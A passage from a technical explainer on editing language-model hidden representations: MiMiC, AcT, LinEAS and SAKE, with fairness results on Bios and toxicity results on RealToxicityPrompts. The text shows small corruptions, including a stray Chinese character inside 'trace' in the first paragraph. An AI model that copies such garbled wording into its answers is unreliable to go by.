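and therefore B = | tr Σₛ − tr Σₜ − ‖μₛ − μₜ‖² |. After MiMiC, the source class has mean μₜ and covariance Σₜ. The traces cancel, the distance between the means is zero, and B = 0 whatever the distributions look like.

Equal means and equal total variance are enough for this result, because the tr在 of a covariance matrix in the formula is the total variance over all coordinates. A mean shift followed by a uniform scaling about the target mean would achieve this with one extra number, √(tr Σₜ / tr Σₛ), instead of a whole matrix. B can also be zero when a linear classifier can find the class. For example, if the source class is N(0, 5) and the target class is N(1, 4), the means differ but both expected squared distances are 10.

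Vectors can also cluster by class when B = 0. Suppose the source class has variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the target class has the reverse. The two clouds form a cross, and most vectors have neighbours mainly from their own class, although B is zero before any edit. MiMiC would repair this example because the covariances differ, but it can't repair clustering when the classes have equal means and covariances. For example, let the source vectors form four tight clumps to the north, south, east and west of the origin, and let the target vectors form four clumps at the same distance to the north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west. MiMiC leaves all of these vectors in place, and nearly every vector's nearest neighbours belong to its own class.

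Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the local neighbourhood may still encode the class, and they count actual neighbours in their fairness experiments. The theorem doesn't guarantee success on this test, so any success is evidence about the shape of real representations.

### Estimating the covariance

We have treated the two means and covariances as known so far, but in practice we estimate them from examples. MiMiC requires estimating many more numbers than the mean shift does. For Llama-2-7B, whose hidden representations have 4,096 entries, the mean shift has 4,096 numbers and the matrix A has 16.8 million. The computation needed for the matrix roots also grows with the cube of the dimension D.

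An affine map is still far easier to estimate than an unrestricted transport map. Flamary and colleagues prove that the error of the estimated affine map shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples in each class, so four times the data halves the error. For transport maps in general, they cite a lower bound on the error of order n^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^D times as much data, or about a million times as much in 20 dimensions.

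Their guarantee requires at least as many source examples as dimensions, and variance above some fixed positive number in every direction. Hidden representations can easily violate these conditions. In the earlier example, the 500 toxic sentences in 2,000 dimensions vary in at most 499 independent directions, so Σₛ^(−½) doesn't exist. If the target class varies in more directions than they do, no other affine map can match its covariance either.

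The usual remedy is regularisation, the small number r added to the diagonal of each covariance. Singh and colleagues computed the map with PythonOT, a free software library that sets r to 0.000001 by default. Where the two clouds have a principal direction in common, the map then stretches it by

√((σₜ² + r) / (σₛ² + r))

The size of r can matter a lot. Suppose the source examples do not vary in some direction in which the target variance is 1. With the default r, the map stretches that direction by a factor of 1,000, so a new toxic sentence 0.1 from the source mean in that direction ends up 100 from the target mean. With r = 0.01 the factor is about 10, and with r = 0.5 it is 1.7. As r grows, every factor approaches 1 and the edit approaches the mean shift. A large r therefore prevents extreme stretching but gives up some of the matching that MiMiC was meant to provide.

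Another remedy is to reduce the dimension first. In their experiments with biographies, Singh and colleagues cut the Llama-2-7B vectors to 768 entries with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. This works for a separate classifier trained on the shortened vectors. A language model needs the full vector to continue generating text, so an engineer would have to restore the discarded directions after the edit. Abdullaev and colleagues instead include a covariance for every cluster in their theory but drop these from the practical method, because large, noisy covariance matrices take a lot of computation and are numerically unstable.

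Stretching also makes an edit riskier when it reaches the wrong vectors. If the engineer's classifier mistakes target vectors for source vectors in the first example, the mean shift turns the target distribution N(3, 4) into N(6, 4), but 3 + 2x turns it into N(9, 16).

### Editing a fact with the same map

The two classes can also be defined by the answer a language model is about to give, rather than by kinds of text such as toxic and non-toxic. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses the same map to change a single fact in a model, such as who the US president is. Its source class contains hidden representations from just before the model gives the old answer, and its target class contains those from just before it gives the new one.

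To collect them, they have a language model write about 100 paraphrases of a prompt such as "The US president is". For some tests they add prompts about consequences of the fact, such as the name of the president's son. They run each prompt through the model and store the last layer's vector for the last token. For the target class, they start the same prompt with an instruction not to give the old answer and to repeat a sentence containing the new one. They then fit MiMiC's formula to the two sets. When a user enters a prompt, the method measures the distance from its embedding to the centre of the stored prompts, and applies the map only if that distance is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts.

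Scialanga and colleagues compared the map with a plain mean shift that used the same examples and threshold. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first two rows come from 2,000 edits in Counterfact, a benchmark for fact editing, and the others from a benchmark about well-known subjects.

| Prompt | GPT2-XL, mean shift | GPT2-XL, MiMiC's map | Llama-2-7B, mean shift | Llama-2-7B, MiMiC's map |
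|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 85.1 | 97.0 | 91.1 | 97.7 |
| Paraphrases | 35.5 | 84.9 | 40.7 | 82.0 |
| A further relation (the president's son) | 47.9 | 50.0 | 20.8 | 44.3 |
| Subject described indirectly | 32.1 | 33.3 | 20.6 | 27.6 |
| Another name for the subject | 52.7 | 54.6 | 50.2 | 53.3 |

Matching the covariance more than doubles the success rate on paraphrases in both models. On consequences of the fact, it helps Llama-2-7B much more than GPT2-XL, which gains only one or two points. In GPT2-XL, ROME, an earlier method that rewrites some of the model's weights, does better on the edited prompt (99.6%) but worse on paraphrases (73.7%).

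The gain on paraphrases is surprising given how few examples there were. On Counterfact, each edit had at most 200 source vectors and 100 target vectors, in a space of 1,600 dimensions for GPT2-XL and 4,096 for Llama-2-7B. Scialanga and colleagues set r to 0.01 for GPT2-XL and 0.5 for Llama-2-7B, both far above the library's default. In any direction in which neither set of examples varies, the regularised map does exactly what the mean shift does, so the whole improvement comes from fewer than 300 directions. The gain may arise because the target vectors lie close together, since the same instruction and the same new answer precede all of them. The map would then pull an unusual paraphrase towards the target mean, whereas the mean shift would leave it as far from the centre as it was.

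## Do the edits make classifiers fairer?

A classifier that reads biographies may recognise men's professions more reliably than women's. Editing the hidden representations of men's biographies to resemble those of women's should reduce this difference, because it leaves the classifier less information to distinguish them. Erasing gender information could also work, because predicting a profession doesn't require knowing a person's gender.

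Singh and colleagues tested both approaches on Bios, a dataset that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. It consists of short biographies from the web, each labeled with a binary gender and one of 28 professions. The version that Saillenfest used has 399,423 biographies. About 54% are of men, and about 30% are of professors.

### The true-positive-rate gap

A classifier's true positive rate for a profession is the share of people in that profession whom it classifies correctly. If a classifier correctly identifies 80 of 100 male surgeons and 60 of 100 female surgeons, the rates are 0.8 and 0.6, and the gap for surgeons is 0.2.

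Singh and colleagues combine the gaps for all professions into one number by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Gaps of 0.2 for surgeons, −0.1 for nurses and 0 for teachers give √(0.05/3) ≈ 0.13. A rare profession counts as much as a common one like professor, and large gaps count more than small ones. A gap of 0.5 in one of the 28 professions and none in the others would give 0.094. A perfect classifier would score zero even if nearly all the nurses were women. From here on, "gap" means this combined figure.

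### Results on Bios

Singh and colleagues computed one vector per biography with BERT, GPT-2 or Llama-2-7B. They used a small neural network to predict each person's gender from the vector, then moved the vectors it classified as male towards the female class. Next, they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict professions from the resulting vectors. For comparison, they tested LEACE and a post-processing method by Xian and colleagues (2023), which adjusts a classifier's predictions after training. That method didn't converge on the Llama vectors.

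| Edit | BERT gap | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama-2-7B gap | Llama-2-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Post-processing | 0.146 | 74.2% | 0.112 | 62.7% | – | – |
| Mean shift | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

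MiMiC reduces the gap by about 40% for BERT and Llama-2-7B and by 58% for GPT-2, and it lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The mean shift accounts for much of the reduction on GPT-2 but very little on the other two models.

LEACE and the mean shift give similar gaps, which makes sense because both aim at linear guardedness and the profession classifier is linear. A gap remains because guardedness applies to men and women as whole groups. The vectors of male and female surgeons can still have different means if differences in other professions cancel out the difference among surgeons.

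Covariance can affect even a linear classifier, because the share of surgeons on the correct side of its boundary depends on how widely their vectors scatter as well as on where their mean lies. MiMiC matches the covariance of all men to that of all women, but its derivation doesn't guarantee a match within each profession, so the smaller gap is an empirical result.

Singh and colleagues sampled 1,000 biographies and counted how many of each one's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity shared its gender label. After MiMiC, about 52% of the nearest 128 neighbours did. The mean shift was less effective at reducing this clustering. They take 52% as the chance level because 52% of their biographies are of men, but that is the chance level only for a man's biography. Averaged over both genders, it is 0.52² + 0.48², or about 50.1%, so a slight tendency to cluster by gender may remain.

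### Dialect and sentiment

Singh and colleagues then varied the bias in the data. They used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, labelled as positive or negative using emojis. Every subset was split equally between the two dialects and between the two sentiments, but the share of African-American English among the positive tweets ranged from 50% to 95%. The edit moved Llama-2-7B's vectors for Standard American English towards those for African-American English, and a logistic regression predicted sentiment.

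| African-American English among positive tweets | Gap: no edit | Gap: mean shift | Gap: MiMiC | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: mean shift | Accuracy: MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 88.1% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives an accuracy of 75.9% before the edit and 75.1% after it for the balanced subset, and 63.5% after it for the most skewed one.)

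Without an edit, the gap triples as the data become more skewed, but with either edit it stays at or below about 0.05 until the share reaches 95%. The mean shift does as well as MiMiC, with a smaller gap in seven of the ten subsets.

The design of the experiment may explain why covariance matching adds nothing. Let p be the share of African-American English tweets that are positive, which makes the share for Standard American English 1 − p. Let v be the difference between the mean representations of positive and negative tweets. If v is the same in both dialects, the mix of sentiments adds p(1 − p)vvᵀ to the covariance of each, so the skew moves the dialects' means apart without making their covariances differ. In Bios, the mix of professions can give men and women different covariances. For example, if half the men and a tenth of the women were surgeons and everyone else were a nurse, then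 p(1 − p), with p now the share of surgeons, would be 0.25 for men and 0.09 for women.

The same algebra accounts for the loss of accuracy. If d is the difference due to dialect alone, the difference between the dialect means is

d + (2p − 1)v

In the balanced subset, the second term is zero. At p = 0.95 it is 0.9v, so the mean shift moves a negative tweet in Standard American English nine tenths of the way to where a positive one would be. Accuracy fell to 64.7%. Some loss was inevitable, because the unedited classifier could use dialect to predict sentiment. But accuracy was 84.5% in the balanced subset, where dialect didn't help predict sentiment, so the fall to 64.7% means the edit also hid evidence of sentiment itself.

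### If the classifier was trained before the edit

Gender is correlated with profession in Bios too, so the difference between the male and female means partly reflects their different professions. Suppose a single coordinate is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, whatever their gender, and that 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons. A threshold of 0.5 makes no errors. The mean shift subtracts 0.6 from every man's value, which puts male surgeons at 0.4 and male nurses at −0.6. The old threshold still identifies every female surgeon but now misses every male surgeon, so the gap for surgeons rises from 0 to 1. A classifier trained on the edited values could set its threshold at 0.2 and again make no errors.

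Singh and colleagues trained their profession classifier after the edit, so it could adapt in this way. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained theirs on unedited vectors and did not retrain it after the edit. They also moved women's vectors towards men's and used a deeper neural network instead of a logistic regression.

| Vectors from | Gap: mean shift | Gap: MiMiC | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: mean shift | Accuracy: MiMiC |
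|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.109 | 0.154 | 80.5% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.115 | 0.178 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.100 | 0.141 | 83.4% | 82.3% | 77.1% |

MiMiC now has the larger gap and the lower accuracy for every model, the reverse of the 2024 ranking. Simai and colleagues do not report the gap for unedited vectors, but MiMiC's gap of 0.154 for BERT is almost the same as the 0.155 that Singh and colleagues measured without any edit, so MiMiC may not have reduced the gap at all. Simai and colleagues attribute the poor result to lower compatibility with the existing classifier. A likely reason is that MiMiC also stretches the directions that separate professions, to compensate for the different mix of professions among men and women.

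Covariance matching can help even when the network can't adapt, as it did when Scialanga and colleagues edited facts in a frozen language model. But their two classes came from the same prompts, so the classes didn't also differ in something like profession.

In 2026, Saillenfest tried a third arrangement, training a neural network on 50,000 original BERT vectors and 50,000 edited counterparts, then applying it to unedited vectors. The gap on Bios fell from 0.171 to 0.136 with the mean shift and to 0.099 with MiMiC's map, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 73.9% and 73.3%, respectively. So MiMiC still reduces the gap on Bios more than the mean shift does when the classifier changes, as long as the training data includes edited vectors. On a balanced set of dialect tweets, the gap changed little, from 0.155 to 0.154 with the mean shift and 0.144 with MiMiC's map.

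### The gender predictor and the choice of measure

Training on edited copies also avoids a practical problem with the 2024 design, which has to guess each person's gender before deciding whether to edit their vector. Singh and colleagues' predictor was right 96.8% of the time, so about one biography in 31 got the wrong treatment. In a two-dimensional simulation of his own method, Saillenfest found that such errors moved points in roughly the opposite of the correct direction. Simai and colleagues report at least 99.4% accuracy for their predictor.

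Singh and colleagues shifted the representations of men towards those of women. They say that they chose this direction for convenience, and that the direction made little difference in preliminary experiments. They also warn that shifting representations in one direction could reinforce existing biases.

The gap measures only one kind of fairness. Another, demographic parity, requires a classifier to assign each profession equally often to men and women, regardless of their true professions. Even a perfect classifier violates it when men and women have different professions. In Saillenfest's test on Bios, the violation fell from 0.568 to 0.534 with the mean shift and to 0.449 with MiMiC's map. MiMiC's map also did better on the gap, but it reduced this violation by only about a fifth. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also measures the correlation between a profession's gap and the percentage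 of its members who are of a given gender. This shows whether a classifier's errors follow the imbalance in the data, which the combined gap doesn't measure.

### Removing gender from nonlinear classifiers too

Since 2024, much of the work on fair representations has aimed to hide gender from nonlinear classifiers as well. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier methods by using ten classifiers to try to recover gender and keeping the highest accuracy. On ordinary BERT vectors for Bios, even the most successful earlier method left gender accuracy about 8 points above chance. On vectors from a BERT further trained to predict professions, the figure was 14 points.

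Obliviator repeatedly trains a small network to reduce a measure of nonlinear statistical dependence between the vectors and gender. It brings gender accuracy close to chance, but also greatly reduces profession accuracy. According to Simai and colleagues, once gender accuracy on BERT vectors is down to about 56%, profession accuracy is 56% with Obliviator, or 61% if it can use the profession labels during erasure, and about 74% with their own method. Their method compresses each vector into a code that should contain no information about gender, and trains a second network to rebuild the vector from the code and the gender label. Giving the second network the other gender label switches the vector's gender instead of erasing it. In the test with the fixed profession classifier, this switching edit had a gap of 0.105 for BERT, hardly better than the 0.109 of the mean shift.

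More thorough erasure can reduce the gap further, though it often lowers accuracy much more. In Saillenfest's comparison, two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, cut the gap on Bios from 0.164 to 0.082 and 0.056, but profession accuracy dropped from 80.0% to 55.4% and 51.2%. His own erasure method cut the gap to 0.091, with 70.2% accuracy.

Even perfect erasure can't guarantee a gap of zero. In the example of surgeons and nurses, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons. A classifier whose input contains no information about gender must label the same share of men and women as surgeons. If that share is 50%, it misses at least three of every eight male surgeons, although it could find every female surgeon. Equalising the rates at which it finds male and female surgeons would create a gap for nurses, unless its predictions were unrelated to profession. Simai and colleagues also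 caution that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness, since an attribute can be entangled with information the task needs.

The loss of accuracy from erasure also depends on the model that produced the vectors. When Akbari and colleagues used the profession labels, they brought gender accuracy on DeepSeek's vectors close to chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. They conclude that the larger loss on other models reflects the dependencies those models have learned, and not necessarily a link between gender and profession in the world. The loss also depends on the data used for erasure. When they skewed the mix of dialects and sentiments in a set of tweets, as Singh and colleagues had done, hiding the dialect reduced sentiment accuracy more.

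## How are the edits applied while a model writes, and do they reduce toxic text?

A classifier uses only one vector per biography, so one edit is enough. A language model computes new vectors for every token it generates, and each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the edit has to run again at every step.

Suppose the text so far is "After the game, the coach" and the edit comes after one of the model's layers. One step then goes as follows:

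1. The layers up to that point compute a vector for the last token, "coach".
2. A rule called a gate decides whether the vector belongs to the source class, which here is toxic text.
3. If it does, the edit replaces the vector. If not, the vector stays as it is.
4. The remaining layers turn the vector into a probability for every possible next token.
5. The program draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text.

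The position of the edit matters because each layer processes a token using the vectors that the layer below computed for that token and earlier ones. An edit in the middle of the network therefore carries over to the rest of the text, whereas an edit after the last layer affects only the choice of the next token.

### Choosing which vectors to edit

Nobody has labelled a half-written sentence as toxic or harmless, so the gate has to guess. In their generation experiment, Singh and colleagues edit a vector h if it lies closer to the source mean than to the target mean:

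‖h − μₛ‖ < ‖h − μₜ‖

Squaring both sides and cancelling ‖h‖² gives a linear classifier with its boundary halfway between the means. With μₛ = (0, 0) and μₜ = (3, 4), the rule selects any vector with 3h₁ + 4h₂ < 12.5. For the vector (1, 1), the left side equals 7, so the mean shift moves it to (4, 5), where the left side equals 32. Singh and colleagues found that this rule controlled generation better than trained classifiers did.

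A yes-or-no gate can edit one sentence's vector and leave another's unchanged even when the two are almost identical. In the example, a vector that scores 12.4 moves to 37.4, far beyond the target mean of 25, while one that scores 12.6 stays where it is.

### The GPT-2 test

Singh and colleagues fitted their edits to Jigsaw, a public dataset of online comments labelled by people as toxic or non-toxic. They ran the comments through GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, and kept the last layer's vector for the last token, because only that token's vector can depend on the whole comment. As the model wrote, they edited the last layer's vector at every step.

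GPT-2 scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of this vector's entries. The mean shift therefore raises or lowers a given token's score by the same amount whatever the context. MiMiC's adjustment also depends on the current vector.

For the test, the model continued 10,000 harmless sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection taken from the web. It wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening, and Perspective API, an online service, estimated the probability that a person would find each one toxic. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 estimates, averaged over all openings.

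The other two columns below give perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 25 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 25 equally likely tokens. The larger GPT-2 XL predicted the continuations, so a high figure suggests unnatural text. The edited model itself predicted WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, so a rise indicates that the edit made the model worse at handling ordinary text.

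| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.39 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift with the gate | 0.33 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| MiMiC with the gate | 0.29 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean shift on every vector | 0.28 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC on every vector | 0.17 | 36.4 | 54.0 |
| DAPT (further training) | 0.27 | 30.3 | – |
| DExperts (two extra models) | 0.21 | 27.2 | – |

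With the gate, MiMiC reduces toxicity more than the mean shift but makes the continuations less natural. DAPT, which trains the model further on non-toxic text, does about as well as MiMiC. DExperts does better on both measures. It adjusts each token's probability using two additional models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. The edits require only means and covariances, not additional training.

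Without the gate, MiMiC reduces toxicity below even the level of DExperts but more than doubles perplexity on Wikipedia articles, so Singh and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison. The mean shift, applied to every vector without a gate, gives about the same toxicity as MiMiC with the gate and slightly lower perplexity on Wikipedia, though the continuations are a little less natural. So in this test, matching the covariance had no clear advantage over simply shifting more vectors.

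Singh and colleagues suspect that their edits fell short of the best trained methods partly because they fitted the edits to the last tokens of finished comments but applied them in the middle of unfinished sentences. A comment's last token is often a full stop, whereas the vector for a mid-sentence word helps predict the next word, so mid-sentence vectors may have a quite different mean and covariance. One of the sample continuations from the edited model ends by repeating the word "science".

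### A separate map for every neuron

Activation Transport (AcT), a method by Rodríguez and colleagues, gives each entry of a vector (which the paper calls a neuron's activation) its own map. It fits the maps to sentence averages and edits many layers at once.

To fit the map for one neuron, AcT sorts the neuron's values for the source sentences and for the target sentences. It pairs the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. On a line, this pairing is the optimal coupling. AcT then fits a straight line ωa + β to the pairs by least squares:

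ω = Σãb̃ / Σã² and β = m_b − ωm_a

Here m_a and m_b are the source and target means, and ã and b̃ are the sorted values minus their means.

Suppose a neuron has the values A = (0, 1, 2) for three toxic sentences and B = (4, 6, 11) for three non-toxic ones. The means are 1 and 7, so ã = (−1, 0, 1) and b̃ = (−3, −1, 4). The slope is 7/2 = 3.5 and the intercept is 7 − 3.5 = 3.5. The map sends 0, 1 and 2 to 3.5, 7 and 10.5, which is close to 4, 6 and 11. A constant shift would add 6 to every value and give 6, 7 and 8. (The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has Σb̃² in the denominator of the slope. This looks like a misprint, because it would give a slope of 7/26 and squeeze the three values into the range from 6.7 to 7.3.)

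On a single coordinate, MiMiC's slope is the ratio of the standard deviations, which is 3.61 in this example. AcT's slope is that ratio times the correlation between the two sorted lists, here 0.97, so it is never larger than MiMiC's. The two slopes are equal only if the target values are an exact stretched and shifted copy of the source values.

Mapping each neuron separately takes little memory. AcT stores about 240,000 numbers to edit 52 normalization layers of Gemma-2-2B, each with 2,304 neurons, while full matrices like MiMiC's would have 276 million entries. Fitting one dimension at a time also avoids the large errors of estimating transport maps in many dimensions.

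The drawback of mapping each neuron separately is that it doesn't change the correlation between neurons. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.5 for toxic sentences and −0.5 for non-toxic ones, their correlation for the toxic sentences is still 0.5 after the edit, and a later layer could still respond to the difference. MiMiC would change the correlation to −0.5.

### Order of fitting, strength and range

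Edits at several layers can interfere with each other. Suppose the class means differ by 2 on some neuron at one layer, and the next layer passes the value on unchanged. Adding 2 at the first layer closes the gap, so adding 2 again at the next layer overshoots. AcT avoids this by fitting its maps one layer at a time. It fits the maps for the first layer, runs the model with them in place, uses the new values recorded at the second layer to fit the maps there, and continues through the remaining layers.

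Rodríguez and colleagues compared this procedure with fitting all layers at once on the unedited model. Fitting the layers in order gave lower toxicity in all six comparisons, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. For example, with the linear map on Gemma-2-2B's normalization layers, toxicity was 0.56% when the layers were fitted in order and 0.65% when they were fitted all at once.

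The strength λ sets how much of the way each value moves:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At strength 0.5, the value 2 in the example moves to 6.25, halfway to 10.5. At strength 1 it reaches 10.5, and there is no theoretical reason to use a strength above 1.

When the aim is to remove a concept, AcT edits only values within the range of the source examples, here from 0 to 2. Without this limit, a new value of 4 would move to 17.5, although the largest target value was 11. The limit prevents such extreme results by leaving the 4 unchanged, but it also makes the edit jump at the edge of the range, since 2 moves to 10.5 and 2.01 doesn't move. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, removing the limit increased perplexity. Rodríguez and colleagues don't use the limit when adding a concept.

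Maps fitted to last tokens reduced toxicity slightly more than maps fitted to averages, to 0.47% rather than 0.70%, but they did more damage to the model's general ability. On MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions on which guessing gets 25% right, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 53.1% to 48.5% with last tokens and to 51.9% with averages.

### Toxicity with AcT

For the main test, the models continued 1,000 randomly chosen openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier built on the text encoder RoBERTa labelled each continuation as toxic or not. The table compares the linear map with a version of AcT that only shifts the mean, and with two earlier methods, AURA and ITI. AURA weakens the neurons that best distinguish toxic text, and ITI moves vectors along the direction of a trained linear classifier. For each method, Rodríguez and colleagues chose the type of layer and the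 strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 1.

| Edit | Gemma-2-2B: toxic | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: toxic | Llama-3-8B: perplexity | Llama-3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| AURA | 2.12% | 14.18 | 53.0% | 1.90% | 9.52 | 65.5% |
| ITI | 0.74% | 14.90 | 52.6% | 1.60% | 9.48 | 64.7% |
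| AcT, mean only | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| AcT, linear | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

On Gemma-2-2B, AcT reduces the number of toxic continuations from about 42 in 1,000 to about 6. Stretching the values as well as shifting them doesn't reduce toxicity any further than shifting alone, and it raises perplexity more. On Llama-3-8B, the two versions are also about equally effective according to this classifier.

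The measured reduction depends on how toxicity is judged. Rodríguez and colleagues also used a language model, Llama-3-8B-instruct, to classify the continuations. For Gemma-2-2B, it classified 13.4% as toxic before the edit and 4.1% after it with either version, a threefold reduction compared with sevenfold by the other measure. For Llama-3-8B, it classified fewer continuations as toxic with the mean version (5.6%) than with the linear one (6.7%).

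AcT edits vectors whether or not they come from the source class. It changes those of a Wikipedia article or an exam question the same way it changes those of an insult, which probably explains much of the drop in MMLU accuracy.

### Adding a concept instead of removing one

Stretching matters more when the target class is a specific concept. For each of seven concepts, such as football, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps from 700 sentences about other things to 700 sentences containing the concept. They then generated 500 sentences with Gemma-2-2B at each of several strengths and used Llama-3-8B-instruct to judge whether the concept was present.

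With the linear map, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1, where the median concept appeared in 87% of sentences. At higher strengths, perplexity rose quickly and the concept appeared less often. With the mean version, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 2.5, which moves every vector two and a half times the distance between the class means.

One possible explanation is that sentences about one concept resemble each other more than sentences in general do. The linear map can then pull scattered vectors together around the target mean, while a constant shift has to overshoot to bring the farthest ones close enough. Avoiding toxicity doesn't require this precision, because non-toxic text can be about almost anything.

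ITI did about as well as the linear map, but only at a strength of about 5, and its best strength was different for toxicity. The linear map's practical advantage is therefore that an engineer can leave the strength at 1 instead of searching for the best value.

The linear map did slightly better than the mean version on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. With the linear map, the share of questions where the model ranked the correct answer first rose from 21.1% to 26.0% on Gemma-2-2B and from 25.5% to 33.2% on Llama-3-8B. With the mean version, it rose to 25.1% and 32.9%. The linear map also lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.6 points on Gemma-2-2B and 0.6 points on Llama-3-8B.

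The same formulas also work on image generators. For Stable Diffusion XL, Rodríguez and colleagues used ordinary captions as the source class and the same captions with added style descriptions, such as "watercolor", as the target class. At full strength, a classifier recognized the requested style in about 95% of images, up from about 12%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Intermediate strengths gave intermediate amounts of style, which is hard to achieve with a written prompt.

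### Training all the maps together

Fitting the maps in layer order lets each one account for earlier maps but not later ones. A map that brings one layer's values close to the target may still cause a mismatch in a later layer. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore train all the maps together in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, later renamed *LinEAS* (linear end-to-end activation steering).

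Each neuron still has its own slope and intercept. The source sentences pass through the network with all the edits in place, and the target sentences pass through the unedited network. For each neuron, training sorts both sets of values, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences. In the AcT example, this average is 4.67 for the constant shift and 0.5 for the line. Training sums these averages over all neurons and layers, and adjusts every slope and intercept by gradient descent to reduce the total.

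The maps need few examples. For the toxicity test, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw. They compared LinEAS with AcT and with reinforcement learning, which trained additional weights to score well on the same classifier that later measured toxicity. The table shows the share of toxic continuations for 2,546 prompts from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), which is designed to provoke toxic text.

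| Model | No edit | AcT | LinEAS | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.4% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1% | 13.9% | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6% | 11.1% | 12.1% | 5.1% |

LinEAS clearly reduces toxicity more than AcT on Gemma-2-2B. On the other models, the two differ by little more than the variation between runs, and AcT does slightly better on DeepSeek-7B. LinEAS lowers MMLU accuracy by less than one point on every model. Reinforcement learning leaves much less toxicity on three of the four models, but it has an unfair advantage because it is trained against the same classifier that measures toxicity. It also takes 5,940 seconds, compared with 564 for LinEAS and 16 for AcT.

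Instructing the model in the prompt worked less well than the edits. When Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues put "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" before each opening, Qwen-7B's toxicity on TET fell only to 21.2%, and on RealToxicityPrompts it rose from 3.9% to 6.8%.

The tests also included CAA, an earlier method that adds the difference between the class means to the vectors. One version does this at every layer without accounting for the changes made at earlier layers. On DeepSeek-7B, this version reduced toxicity on TET to 0.3%, but it also raised perplexity on Wikipedia above 1,000 and lowered MMLU accuracy to 23%, about chance. Random words are rarely toxic, so a low toxicity score means little without a measure of how else the edit changed the model.

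Training the maps together also makes it possible to limit how many neurons are edited. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues add a penalty that pushes each slope towards 1 and each intercept towards 0, which leaves most neurons unedited. On Qwen-7B, editing only about 1% of the neurons reduced toxicity about as much as editing all of them, and gave better perplexity and MMLU accuracy.

The penalty also helps when an engineer combines edits. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues fitted separate maps for five concepts, including fishing and night, then applied two in succession. With AcT, both concepts appeared in 1.3% of the generated texts. LinEAS raised this to 16%, and to 19% with the penalty, compared with 17% from prompting for both concepts by name. For a single concept, AcT was more successful, at 82% against 73% for LinEAS. In image generation, ten participants compared styles produced by LinEAS,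 AcT and ITI, and preferred LinEAS in 63% of cases.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, account for later layers without training any maps. They approximate each layer by a linear function and use a standard method from control engineering to calculate how an edit at one layer will affect the following ones. The edit at each layer is

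(β* − v·h)Kv

where v is the unit vector along the difference between the class means, β* is the desired value of v·h, and the matrix K contains the correction for later layers. If β* is 5, a vector with v·h = 2 gets an edit three times as large as one with v·h = 4, and a vector already at 5 gets none.

### Giving some examples more weight

AcT and LinEAS weight every example equally, so a comment labelled toxic because of one swear word affects the map as much as one that is hostile throughout. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, October 2026) gives more weight to the examples that best express the concept.

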